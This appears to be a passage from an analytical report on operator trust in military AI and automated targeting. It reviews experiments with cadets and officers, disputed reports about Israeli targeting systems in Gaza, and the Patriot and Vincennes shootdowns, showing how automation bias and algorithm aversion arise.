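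There is also evidence that skill at the task doesn't explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public. After adjustment for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, they still followed it less than half as often. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap. Practice scores had no clear independent effect in that analysis. People who are better at the task also have more right answers that wrong advice could change, which should have raised the cadets' rate.

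Five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability, though. Someone who is right 70% of the time would get all five right about one time in six, and three or fewer right nearly half the time, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the difference in skill. The score also did not directly measure self-confidence, only how well people did.

The same analysis fits poorly with the training explanation. If cadets resisted wrong advice because they knew more about AI, people with a stronger AI background should have made fewer of these errors, but AI background had no clear effect either. The study's measures of AI knowledge didn't capture whatever protected the cadets, which might have been military training in general, greater effort, or the kind of person West Point admits. To test whether the AI course helps, researchers could randomly assign some cadets to take it a term earlier than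 others and test everyone between the two terms.

People may also keep their own answer because they expect to be blamed for the result. *Algorithm Augmented Work*, a civilian study of workers resolving support tickets, found that the most experienced workers were the best equipped to use an algorithm's advice but rejected it, apparently because they felt more accountable for the consequences. An officer who identifies an aircraft as hostile is accountable for more serious consequences than a support worker, so a low rate of switching to the machine's answer would be even harder to interpret in a real operations centre.

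### What the results mean for the fix phase

The cadets relied more on an adviser when they read on the screen that it was well tested, even though the testing did not affect its accuracy. In this report's terms, the on-screen sentence changed a perception-dependent component of trust but not the performance-dependent one.

It was reasonable for the cadets to consider the claim about testing. They had almost no other information, and in real life a system that has passed extensive tests usually deserves more trust than one that hasn't. But the adviser described as well tested was right only half the time, so a cadet who was right 77% of the time would on average have done better to ignore it. The study shows that cadets respond to a claim about reliability, which helps them calibrate their trust if the claim is true, but it doesn't show that they can tell whether it is.

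Armed forces should therefore be careful about what they tell operators about testing. Software described as "extensively tested" may have passed trials on desert roads but never been tested in a town. Survey respondents were told that the testing covered "these conditions", a detail that a manufacturer's summary might leave out. A commander could give the analyst separate results for desert and town. Other experiments have tested displays of reliability in combat identification.

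The experiment covers only part of the identification problem. It couldn't detect errors of omission, such as overlooking a launcher that the software had missed, because participants couldn't reconsider their answers when no advice came. Their mistakes also didn't hurt anyone or lead to an attack. "Black Box Warfare" found that algorithm aversion was the main problem when Israeli military personnel judged strikes with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026).

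The rates of automation bias also come only from rounds in which participants could check the advice against the picture. In the harder rounds, a feature that might have settled the identification was hidden, as it can be for an analyst looking at a truck half covered by netting. The analyst then needs the software's label more and is less likely to notice if it is wrong. People in the original survey changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, but the cadet study's figures for wrong advice exclude those rounds.

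## Does trust fall when the decision is whether to strike?

The West Point cadets who identified aircraft never had to decide whether to shoot one down. There is some evidence that people trust a machine less when the decision is whether to kill someone. American officers report less trust in AI for strikes than for gathering intelligence, and Israeli personnel in a large experiment were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software. Both results depend heavily on how many civilians might die. Press reports from Gaza, however, describe operators who approved a machine's targets in about 20 seconds each.

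### What American officers say

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers attending the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces will draw their generals and admirals. Nearly 100 gave usable answers. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

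The descriptions varied nine features at random: the platform, its purpose, its precision, its autonomy, the civilians killed, the friendly troops saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation in force and which other country had adopted the technology. This design, a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature changes the rating on average. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

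| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Autonomy: from some human control to none | −0.09 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 |
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |

The officers trusted a system less for strikes than for intelligence collection, but only by about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Civilian deaths had more than four times as large an effect. Features of the systems were combined at random, which produced some odd descriptions, such as a communications relay that killed civilians. But it also allows a comparison of lethal and non-lethal systems with the same consequences, and in that comparison a lethal purpose lowered trust only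 slightly.

Purpose affected trust more in combination with autonomy. When the system carried out strikes, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from any strike system without a human to hold accountable. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those that shared control with a person, so they didn't want as much human control as possible. The platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference to trust.

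The officers' average trust was above neutral even for fully autonomous systems, at 0.59, although Lushenko describes them as sceptical. Trust fell below neutral, to 0.47, for systems that killed the most civilians.

That last result is difficult to apply to a real decision because the descriptions told the officers the outcome, for example that a system had killed a thousand civilians to save two soldiers. An officer who has to approve a strike on the hidden launcher can only estimate how many people will die, often with the help of the software she is deciding whether to trust.

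Lushenko's article for West Point's Modern War Institute presents these findings as evidence about trust in machines on the battlefield, while his 2026 paper applies them to strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad. Both apparently draw on the same survey, since the dates, colleges and officers' comments match. The scenario the officers read doesn't mention strategic decisions. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and invites researchers who disagree to add scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Without such scenarios, his survey can't show whether officers trust a machine less with a decision to go to war than with a battlefield strike.

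In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. They could have held these views without misjudging the systems, since under the threshold formula someone who sees more to gain from the mission can reasonably accept more errors. Saying they would accept an inaccurate system also doesn't mean they would follow its wrong advice, which the West Point cadets did less often than the public.

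### Crewed aircraft for troops under fire

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald studied people who connect aircraft with ground forces, including joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground. Their 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article, "Why Don't Troops Trust Drones," reported that these people preferred crewed aircraft to drones when friendly ground forces were under fire.

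Critics, especially drone operators, contested the finding, according to the Modern War Institute. It is also weak evidence about trust in autonomy, because human crews generally flew the military drones of that period by remote control and decided when to fire. A controller who asked for an aircraft with a pilot on board was therefore choosing between two human crews. He may have doubted how much a remote crew could see, or felt more confident in a pilot who shared some of the danger. He could also have trusted both and still preferred one.

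### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes much closer to a real targeting decision. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of an existing decision-support system and used the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

In a study reported by Shereshevsky, participants decided whether to approve possible strikes based on information from either human intelligence officers or software. The expected harm to civilians also varied. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. The researchers call this algorithmic aversion, and they found no evidence of automation bias.

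The experiment compared two sources of information, so a preference for human sources doesn't rule out automation bias or show that participants rejected good advice. As an invented example, suppose that 60 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and participants approve 80 when human officers propose them and 70 when software does. They are less willing to follow the software, but they still approve at least ten strikes too many.

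The result is still important evidence against the common fear that military personnel will give software special authority because it seems objective. They approved fewer strikes when the recommendation came from software than when it came from a human officer. The participants had military experience, and the sample was much larger than in most military experiments, but their mistakes had no lethal consequences.

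Approval also depended on factors unrelated to the software's quality. A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the paper said that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If that is right, a high approval rate in wartime could partly reflect anger at the enemy.

### Less trust or a higher threshold?

The gap is wider at high levels of civilian harm. This may be because trust in the software falls as the stakes rise, but the same pattern could appear if trust did not change.

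Suppose an officer believes that human analysts identify targets correctly 96% of the time and that the software does 92% of the time. For a truck on an empty road, she requires 90% confidence before approving a strike, so she approves it whichever source proposes it. For a truck beside a block of flats, she requires 95%, so she approves the strike if a human analyst proposes it and rejects it if the software does. Her opinion of the software hasn't changed, but she requires more confidence because a mistake would kill more people.

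Trust might fall as well. The officer may think the software makes more mistakes in towns, and she may be right. She may also expect a harsher investigation if she kills civilians on a computer's advice than on a colleague's. That would make her less willing to use the software, even if her belief about its accuracy stayed the same.

These explanations call for different responses. If the officer underestimates the software, seeing its test results for towns might change her mind. If she simply requires more certainty before risking a block of flats, her caution is consistent with the threshold formula, and trying to increase her trust in the software could do harm. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants, before they decide, how likely the target is to be correct. They could then check whether that estimate falls when more civilians are at risk, or only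 the approval rate does.

### What changed when participants saw the source data

According to the abstract, adding explanations to the replica made participants less averse to the software and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes a stronger claim, that more detailed information eliminated the gap between human and machine sources. According to the reader on Schneier's blog, the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three points of source data, so participants could see some of the evidence behind a recommendation.

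This makes sense if participants in the first experiment judged the source because they had little else to judge. A person who sees only "the system recommends a strike" must decide how much she trusts the system. If she also sees the evidence, she can judge the target herself, and it matters less who proposed the strike. Showing the source data also brings the task closer to information automation, which did less damage than decision aids when the machine was wrong in the sensor-to-shooter experiment.

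If only the second experiment included the source data, as the reader's comment suggests, other differences between the experiments could have contributed to the change. The gap might have narrowed because participants approved more of the software's strikes, fewer of the human officers', or both. More approvals would be an improvement only if the additional strikes approved were mostly sound.

Another reader, who said he had worked with intelligence analysts, raised a problem with showing people source data. An analyst can see the inputs the software displays but can't tell whether it has left anything out. Three items might all support a strike because the evidence is strong, or because the software picked the three that support its conclusion. An operator would also need to see contrary evidence, such as the fact that the suspected militant shares a phone with his brother.

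### Shoot or hold fire

Australian researchers studied a decision closer to the moment of firing. After a pilot study in 2023, they designed a more controlled experiment with 81 trainee officers for 2024, which Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

Each cadet played a gunner in a shelter, covering a reconnaissance team with a remote weapon. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a person approached the team. In one series, the person produced either a rifle or a camera, and in the other either a gun or a phone. Cadets could click a mouse to shoot or let the clip run to its end. Some clips had text labels like those that recognition software produces. Clips with correct labels, incorrect labels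 and no labels appeared equally often.

In the first round, 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 cadets. The labels still made no significant difference.

| Label | Correct decisions, clear footage | Correct decisions, blurred footage |
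|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The study attributes these figures to the rifle-and-camera series alone, but their averages match its totals for all clips.)

Cadets had good reason to ignore the AI's labels. Half the labels were wrong, which made them useless for choosing between "weapon" and "no weapon". The researchers had told the cadets that labels might be wrong, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Their distrust was well calibrated in this experiment, but it would be a serious overreaction to give up after one error on a system that is right 99 times out of 100.

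In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made the same 81 cadets sceptical, but also that people tend to prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar machine. The cadets' confidence fits the second explanation, because most felt sure that they had decided correctly, even when they were wrong and the footage was poor.

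However, the labels may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. The clear round produced about 216 decisions for each kind of label, so a difference between two kinds has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points. In the blurred round the margin is about 12 points. An armed force would care a great deal about a system that caused an extra wrong shot in every 20 decisions, and this experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

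The cadets' answers suggest that they paid some attention to the labels. In the blurred round, cadets reported that the label had negatively affected their decision in 45% of answers about incorrect labels, and that it had helped in 38% of answers about correct labels. But people can't always tell what influenced them, and a cadet who misread the scene could also have blamed a correct label for contradicting her.

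### Were the cadets reluctant to fire?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before firing. They report that, when the footage was clear, cadets made the correct decision 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire, but only 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. If true, this would be direct evidence of caution about lethal action.

The 96.1% and 68.9% figures fit the overall result much better if they describe the decisions the cadets made rather than the two types of scenario. Half of the scenarios called for holding fire, so if the figures were success rates for each half, cadets would have been right about 82.5% of the time, but they were right 77.6% of the time. If the figures describe decisions, 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were correct, and cadets shot in about 68% of the scenarios when only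 about half called for it.

The study's statistical model supports this reading. For an incorrectly labeled person in military clothing in the clear footage, it estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision when he holds a rifle and 32% when he holds a camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of cadets would shoot the person holding the camera, and about 80% would in the blurred footage. The researchers attribute these errors to the camera's unusual shape. The cadets were apparently too ready to fire in the rifle-and-camera series, and correct labels did not significantly improve their decisions.

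This is a different problem from distrusting a machine for recommending killing, because the labels only identified objects. Several cadets also complained that the clips were too slow to create urgency, and a gunner with two seconds to decide might depend on the label much more.

### High stakes and late phases

None of these studies shows how trust changes as an attack moves from one phase to the next. Lushenko compared strikes to non-lethal purposes, *Black Box Warfare* compared high to low civilian harm, and the Australian study compared different labels on the same kind of decision.

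High stakes and late phases often go together, but not always. If software in the find phase misses a launcher about to fire at a city, the error could kill far more people than a wrong decision to attack an isolated truck. Stakes also differ within a phase, as between a strike on an empty desert road and one beside a school. The Israeli result is therefore evidence about how trust varies with the amount of civilian harm within one type of decision, and would be consistent with no change in trust between the fix and target phases.

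### What the reports from Gaza claim

Journalists have described a very different attitude among people who used Israel's systems in Gaza. The main reports come from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that reportedly helped to identify people as suspected militants. The Belgian research group GRIP (2025) writes that in the first weeks of the offensive, Lavender helped to generate data listing 37,000 people as potential targets.

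Sources in an account carried by Today in the Markets said human oversight sometimes lasted no more than 20 seconds. Fortune (2024) repeats the claim that operators checked a target mostly by confirming that it was a man. This check could reveal that a woman or child had picked up a suspect's phone, but not whether a man belonged to an armed group.

In the Australian experiment, some cadets found 20-second clips too long. They were deciding whether a person on a screen held a weapon, which people can often see in a moment. Deciding whether someone belongs to a militant group may require comparing calls, movements and informants' reports, which takes much longer than 20 seconds.

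The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the account. In a statement reported by Fortune, they denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said their procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target. Fortune could not verify the accounts of the original article's unnamed sources.

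The NZ Herald contradicts part of the IDF's description, describing Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. The disagreement matters because a database of records is only information automation, while a score gives the analyst an answer to accept.

Similar disputes surround Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends targets. Media sources say the analyst only confirms a target before a commander approves or rejects it. The IDF describe their goal as a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubts that even the IDF use an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as the reports claim. The legal scholar Tal Mimran, quoted by AFCEA, a professional association for defence communications and intelligence, points out that commanders may disregard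 Gospel's recommendations.

A complete match between the analyst's conclusion and Gospel's would be a valuable safeguard only if the analyst reached theirs before seeing Gospel's. Sharma notes in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* that the operator still has the final decision to hit a target. Commanders also have the right to disregard a recommendation, but we can't tell from either fact how often anyone rejects one.

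### How both accounts could be true

The Israeli experiment and the reports about Lavender may both be accurate. "As little as 20 seconds" describes only the fastest approvals. We would also need to know the typical time, how many targets the operators rejected, and what checks came before their review. A quick final approval would be much less alarming if another analyst had already spent an hour on the file.

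Workload could explain a large part of the difference. Shereshevsky gives the example of a traditional process that finds 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. One person reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take almost 6,200. *Black Box Warfare* measured willingness to approve a strike, which may have little to do with how long an operator facing that many targets spends on each one.

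Orders could have a similar effect. Participants in an experiment can reject a strike without explaining themselves to a commander who wants more targets. In a war, a superior may already have approved the use of the system, its score threshold and the number of civilians who may die. The sources quoted by Today in the Markets said that more than 100 civilian deaths were allowed for one senior Hamas commander. An operator who follows such a policy isn't making the same decision as a participant who weighs the civilian deaths herself.

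The policy may include an accepted error rate. Suppose commanders decide that a list is good enough to attack if 90% of the people on it are militants. An operator who approves names from such a list could know that one in ten is wrong. Her trust in the list would then match its accuracy, and any moral or legal failure would lie in the decision to attack on that basis, which more training about automation bias wouldn't fix.

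People can discount a machine's recommendation only if they know a machine made it. Participants in *Black Box Warfare* could react to the source because the researchers told them what it was, but according to the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived.

Finally, people may be more careful when someone is watching. A reader on Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they were being watched. Soldiers who know that researchers will study their answers have a reason to appear thoughtful, particularly after worldwide criticism of rapid approvals. Operators in a war are watched too, but by superiors who may be counting how many targets they process.

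Researchers could test several of these explanations with the replica they already have. They could give some participants ten strikes to review and others 200 in the same time, tell some that a commander has accepted a 10% error rate, and hide the source of the recommendation from some. If they included wrong strikes and recorded participants' estimates of the software's accuracy, they could also tell whether haste makes people trust the software more or only makes them check it less.

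## What do the Patriot and Aegis shootdowns show about misplaced trust?

An air-defence crew may have only a few minutes to go from finding a target to engaging it, so an error that somebody would catch in a slower attack can lead to a launch. Military investigators have reconstructed two such cases in detail. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet because they acted on the computer's wrong classification. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded accurate data about the aircraft, but the officers came to believe something different.

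### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait on its way back from Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their radar picked up the aircraft, and the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew saw the symbol for one on their screen, coming straight at them. They interrogated the aircraft's identification friend or foe system (IFF), a transponder that answers coded signals, and got no reply. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator.

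The radar had detected a real object, so the error began in the fix phase. The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by flight profile and other features, and its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide. A descending Tornado met these criteria. The Board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria produce more false alarms, just as a low alert threshold does.

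The missing IFF reply added little as a second check, because it was also one of the features the computer used. The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery also hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used, so it could query the Tornado only in the encrypted Mode 4.

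The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. According to the Board, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But waiting is hard to justify for a crew that believes a missile is about to hit its radar.

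Asking someone with a wider view of the airspace would have been a better check. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Training and the rules of engagement also contributed. The Board noted that Patriot crews learn to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew was fully trained, but the training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. The crew's overtrust therefore came partly from its Army training. The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft once the computer had misclassified it.

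### The F/A-18 and the job of supervising

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In *The Human Side of Automation*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report that Patriots successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, in a fully automatic mode while an operator monitored them. They also report an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, particularly in 2003, which they attribute to misclassified tracks. The successes were good evidence that a Patriot could hit a ballistic missile, but much weaker evidence that it could tell a missile from an aircraft. An operator who trusted its classifications more because it had hit missiles would be showing poor specificity, in Lee and See's terms.

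Hawley and colleagues trace how the operator's job changed. Gun crews once found targets by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. By the 1970s, computers could recommend which unit should attack which target. In the early 1980s, the Patriot automated some of these decisions, so its crew could handle more threats at once but spent more time supervising the computer.

Supervising is a different skill, and the study identifies two common problems with it, skill decay and loss of situational awareness. Situational awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The Tornado shootdown is an example of the second problem. The Patriot crew saw the symbol, but they couldn't tell that it depended on very broad criteria or foresee that it would probably change within moments.

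Hawley and colleagues don't recommend going back to manual control, because modern threats approach too fast. But they warn that nobody understands well what supervisors in air defence and many similar jobs have to do, how to support that work or how to train people for it. Telling a crew to stay alert wouldn't have given them the knowledge they lacked about the classification.

### What Aegis recorded

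On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The Airbus, with 290 people on board, climbed normally towards Dubai inside its assigned airway. About seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the *Vincennes* hit it. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew remembered.

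The radar detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. A standing rule required crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the first label came from policy, not software.

In the fix phase, a petty officer queried the aircraft's transponder with a device that picked up replies from a set distance. The distance didn't automatically follow the selected aircraft, and he left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device registered a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, since signals were traveling unusually far through the atmosphere that day. The petty officer announced an F-14, although the main Aegis record for this track held only a Mode III code, the kind that civilian aircraft use.

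Another operator put an F-14 tag on the large screen. An officer then called out that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the combat information centre disputed the F-14 label.

The error grew in the track phase. Some crew members later recalled altitudes thousands of feet from the recorded ones.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude that Aegis recorded | What one or more crew members recalled |
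|---|---|---|---|
| 6:52 | 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft, then a descent |
| 6:53 | 15 | About 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft (another operator recalled 11,000) |
| 6:54:22, launch | 10 | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |
| 6:54:43, impact | 8 | 13,500 ft | About 7,000 ft |

These accounts are memories rather than a record of what people said at the time. Investigators found that one operator's figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. They still accepted that Rogers received reports of a descent shortly before he fired.

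The misplaced trust in the Aegis case was mostly trust in colleagues. The operators' consoles showed the correct altitude, but the large screens that the senior officers used couldn't show altitude in real time. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on an experienced officer beside him for the air picture. That officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console directly in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

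### Did Aegis identify a civilian airliner?

Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official investigation doesn't support that version. Identifying the type of aircraft was left to people, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement for the US Department of Defense that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it.

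Aegis held data showing a steady climb, a position inside an airway and a Mode III code, all of which fitted an airliner. The data were not conclusive, because military aircraft can also send Mode III codes and sometimes followed commercial routes in the Gulf. The labels on the track, "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14, came from the rule and the crew. Aegis gave no advice for anyone to reject, so the case isn't algorithm aversion as this report defines it.

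The petty officer relied too readily on one device's reading, but he attached it to the wrong aircraft, so this isn't a typical case of automation bias either. Kahn and colleagues are right that the crew's beliefs departed from accurate data. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used Aegis as his only source of tactical information.

### Why did the crew report a descent?

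Crowe called the mistaken report of a descent the most puzzling error of all. The investigators leaned towards a psychological explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The operator who reported the descent was convinced that he was watching an attacking F-14, and under stress he may have unconsciously altered the data to fit. They also considered two simpler explanations, that he read out the shrinking distance and others took it for altitude, or that he confused the two numbers himself. Three other people supported his report, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

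The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* blames a reused track number for the mistaken report that the airliner was descending. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as 4474. The computer then matched that track to one from another American ship, the frigate *Sides*, renumbered it 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

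The 1988 timeline partly supports this explanation. An operator briefly selected track 4474 at 6:52, when the jet was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, but its recorded speed was about 380. The system dropped track 4474 about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, which was before the first wrong altitude report to Rogers, according to investigators. The track number may therefore explain the wrong speed better than the wrong altitude.

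We also can't tell how much the reported descent mattered. Crowe doubted that it settled the decision, because the aircraft was approaching, had left an airfield with military traffic and wasn't answering warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

### When waiting helps

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions suggesting an F-14. At about 380 knots, the airliner covered the next ten miles in just over a minute and a half.

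In the Patriot case, a similar delay would probably have changed the symbol on the screen. On the *Vincennes*, extra time could help only if someone looked at the correct altitude, which was available all along. Instead, the delay allowed the false reports of a descent to reach Rogers.

The ship had few other ways to identify the aircraft. The crew had the airline schedule, but Flight 655 had taken off 27 minutes late. Each American ship in the Gulf had only one VHF radio, tuned to the civilian distress frequency. Changing its preset frequencies could take more than an hour, so the crew couldn't easily listen to air traffic control. They broadcast warnings, but investigators found that such warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, probably wasn't monitoring the distress frequency.

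The captain of the *Sides* could have given the *Vincennes* an independent opinion. He had judged the aircraft harmless, and two of his crew had recognised it as a regular airline flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information from Aegis. His trust in the radar was reasonable, but good radar didn't guarantee that the people using it had reached the right conclusion.

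The wrong identification persisted into the assess phase. About 25 minutes after the missiles hit, the *Vincennes* crew reported that they had shot down an F-14. Crowe's first public account repeated much of what the crew believed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he described an aircraft diving outside its normal air corridor. The data tapes later showed that the aircraft had been climbing inside the corridor.

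### What a better display could have changed

A clearer screen would have addressed some of the causes of each accident but not others. The table separates the two kinds of cause, using the investigators' findings and, for the reused track number, the later naval history.

| Cause | What a display could have done | What would still have needed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot's broad missile criteria | Shown which criteria the track met and how closely | The criteria themselves |
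| The Tornado's broken IFF | Warned its crew, who could have followed the procedure for a failed transponder | The fault |
| The Patriot battery's isolation | Little, without data from other units | Communications equipment and planning |
| Patriot crews' training | Prompted the crew to consider a false alarm | Practice with false alarms and with threats specific to Iraq |
| False reports of a descent on the *Vincennes* | Shown the altitude and an upward arrow on the large screen | The officers' habit of accepting reports without checking |
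| The stray military code | Shown that the reply came from the airport's distance | The operator's failure to move the setting |
| The reused track number | Warned that 4474 now meant a different aircraft | The practice of reusing numbers so quickly |
| The airliner's apparent departure from its route | Drawn the 20-mile-wide airway at full width instead of as a single line | The captain's belief that airliners fly along the centre |
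| The automatic "assumed enemy" label | Marked it as a rule and not a finding | The rule |

A small choice in how a screen draws an airway can affect whether an aircraft looks suspicious. Flight 655 was well inside its airway, a little over three miles from the centre line, but Rogers counted that distance as a reason for suspicion. Investigators found that his air-defence adviser's screen drew the airway as a single line, slightly west of its true centre.

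The ship's division of work was a problem that better graphics wouldn't have fixed. Rogers had put his trusted adviser in charge of the air picture, but that officer also had to report on both the air and surface battles to headquarters by radio. The officer who would normally have coordinated air defence was inexperienced in the role and acted largely as a console operator, which removed a check on the reports reaching Rogers. The tapes show this second officer pressing the wrong button five times when the console prompted him to select a weapon.

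A Patriot display that explained the classification might not have saved the Tornado either. It could have listed "steep descent, approaching, no IFF reply", all of which were true, and a crew with a minute to decide and no training in false alarms could have found the list convincing. The crew also needed to know how many friendly aircraft would produce the same list, which they couldn't learn from the classification alone.

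### What changed afterwards

The Navy disciplined nobody after the *Vincennes* investigation, but Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating vital information from the rest. He also wanted senior officers to confirm important reports, particularly ones that arrive just as the captain is about to fire. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist promised to correct the instruction to label every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

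After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Board called for closer coordination between airspace planners and those running operations in the airspace. By May 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations. The Ministry couldn't itself change the Patriot's criteria or the training of American crews, so the Board asked British liaison officers at US Central Command to follow up on what the United States did.

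## Which components of trust can an interface change?

In every phase of the kill chain, an interface can change what operators know about a sensor's accuracy and what they can do about a mistake, but it can't make the sensor more accurate. For example, a cockpit warning can alert a Tornado crew to a failed transponder, but it can't narrow the criteria a Patriot's computer uses to recognise missiles.

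### From performance to reliance

Trust and reliance develop along a causal path:

1. The machine does its task well or badly, which leads to outcomes such as a correct label or a lost track.
2. The operator observes some of those outcomes, along with other evidence such as test results and colleagues' opinions.
3. She forms beliefs about how well the machine works, how it works and what it is for.
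4. Those beliefs, together with her workload, her orders and the time available, lead her to rely on it or not.
5. Her decision and the machine's output together determine what happens to the truck. She may or may not find out whether they were right.

*Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a similar path and separates the machine's part from the user's. The machine provides information, which the paper terms "trustworthiness cues". The user forms perceptions of the machine's performance, process and purpose, which shape attitudes and then behaviour. People can interpret the same cue differently. In one study that the paper cites, novices and computer science students used different rules of thumb to interpret an AI system's explanations. So designers can't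 assume they know what an analyst will believe when she sees a percentage on a screen.

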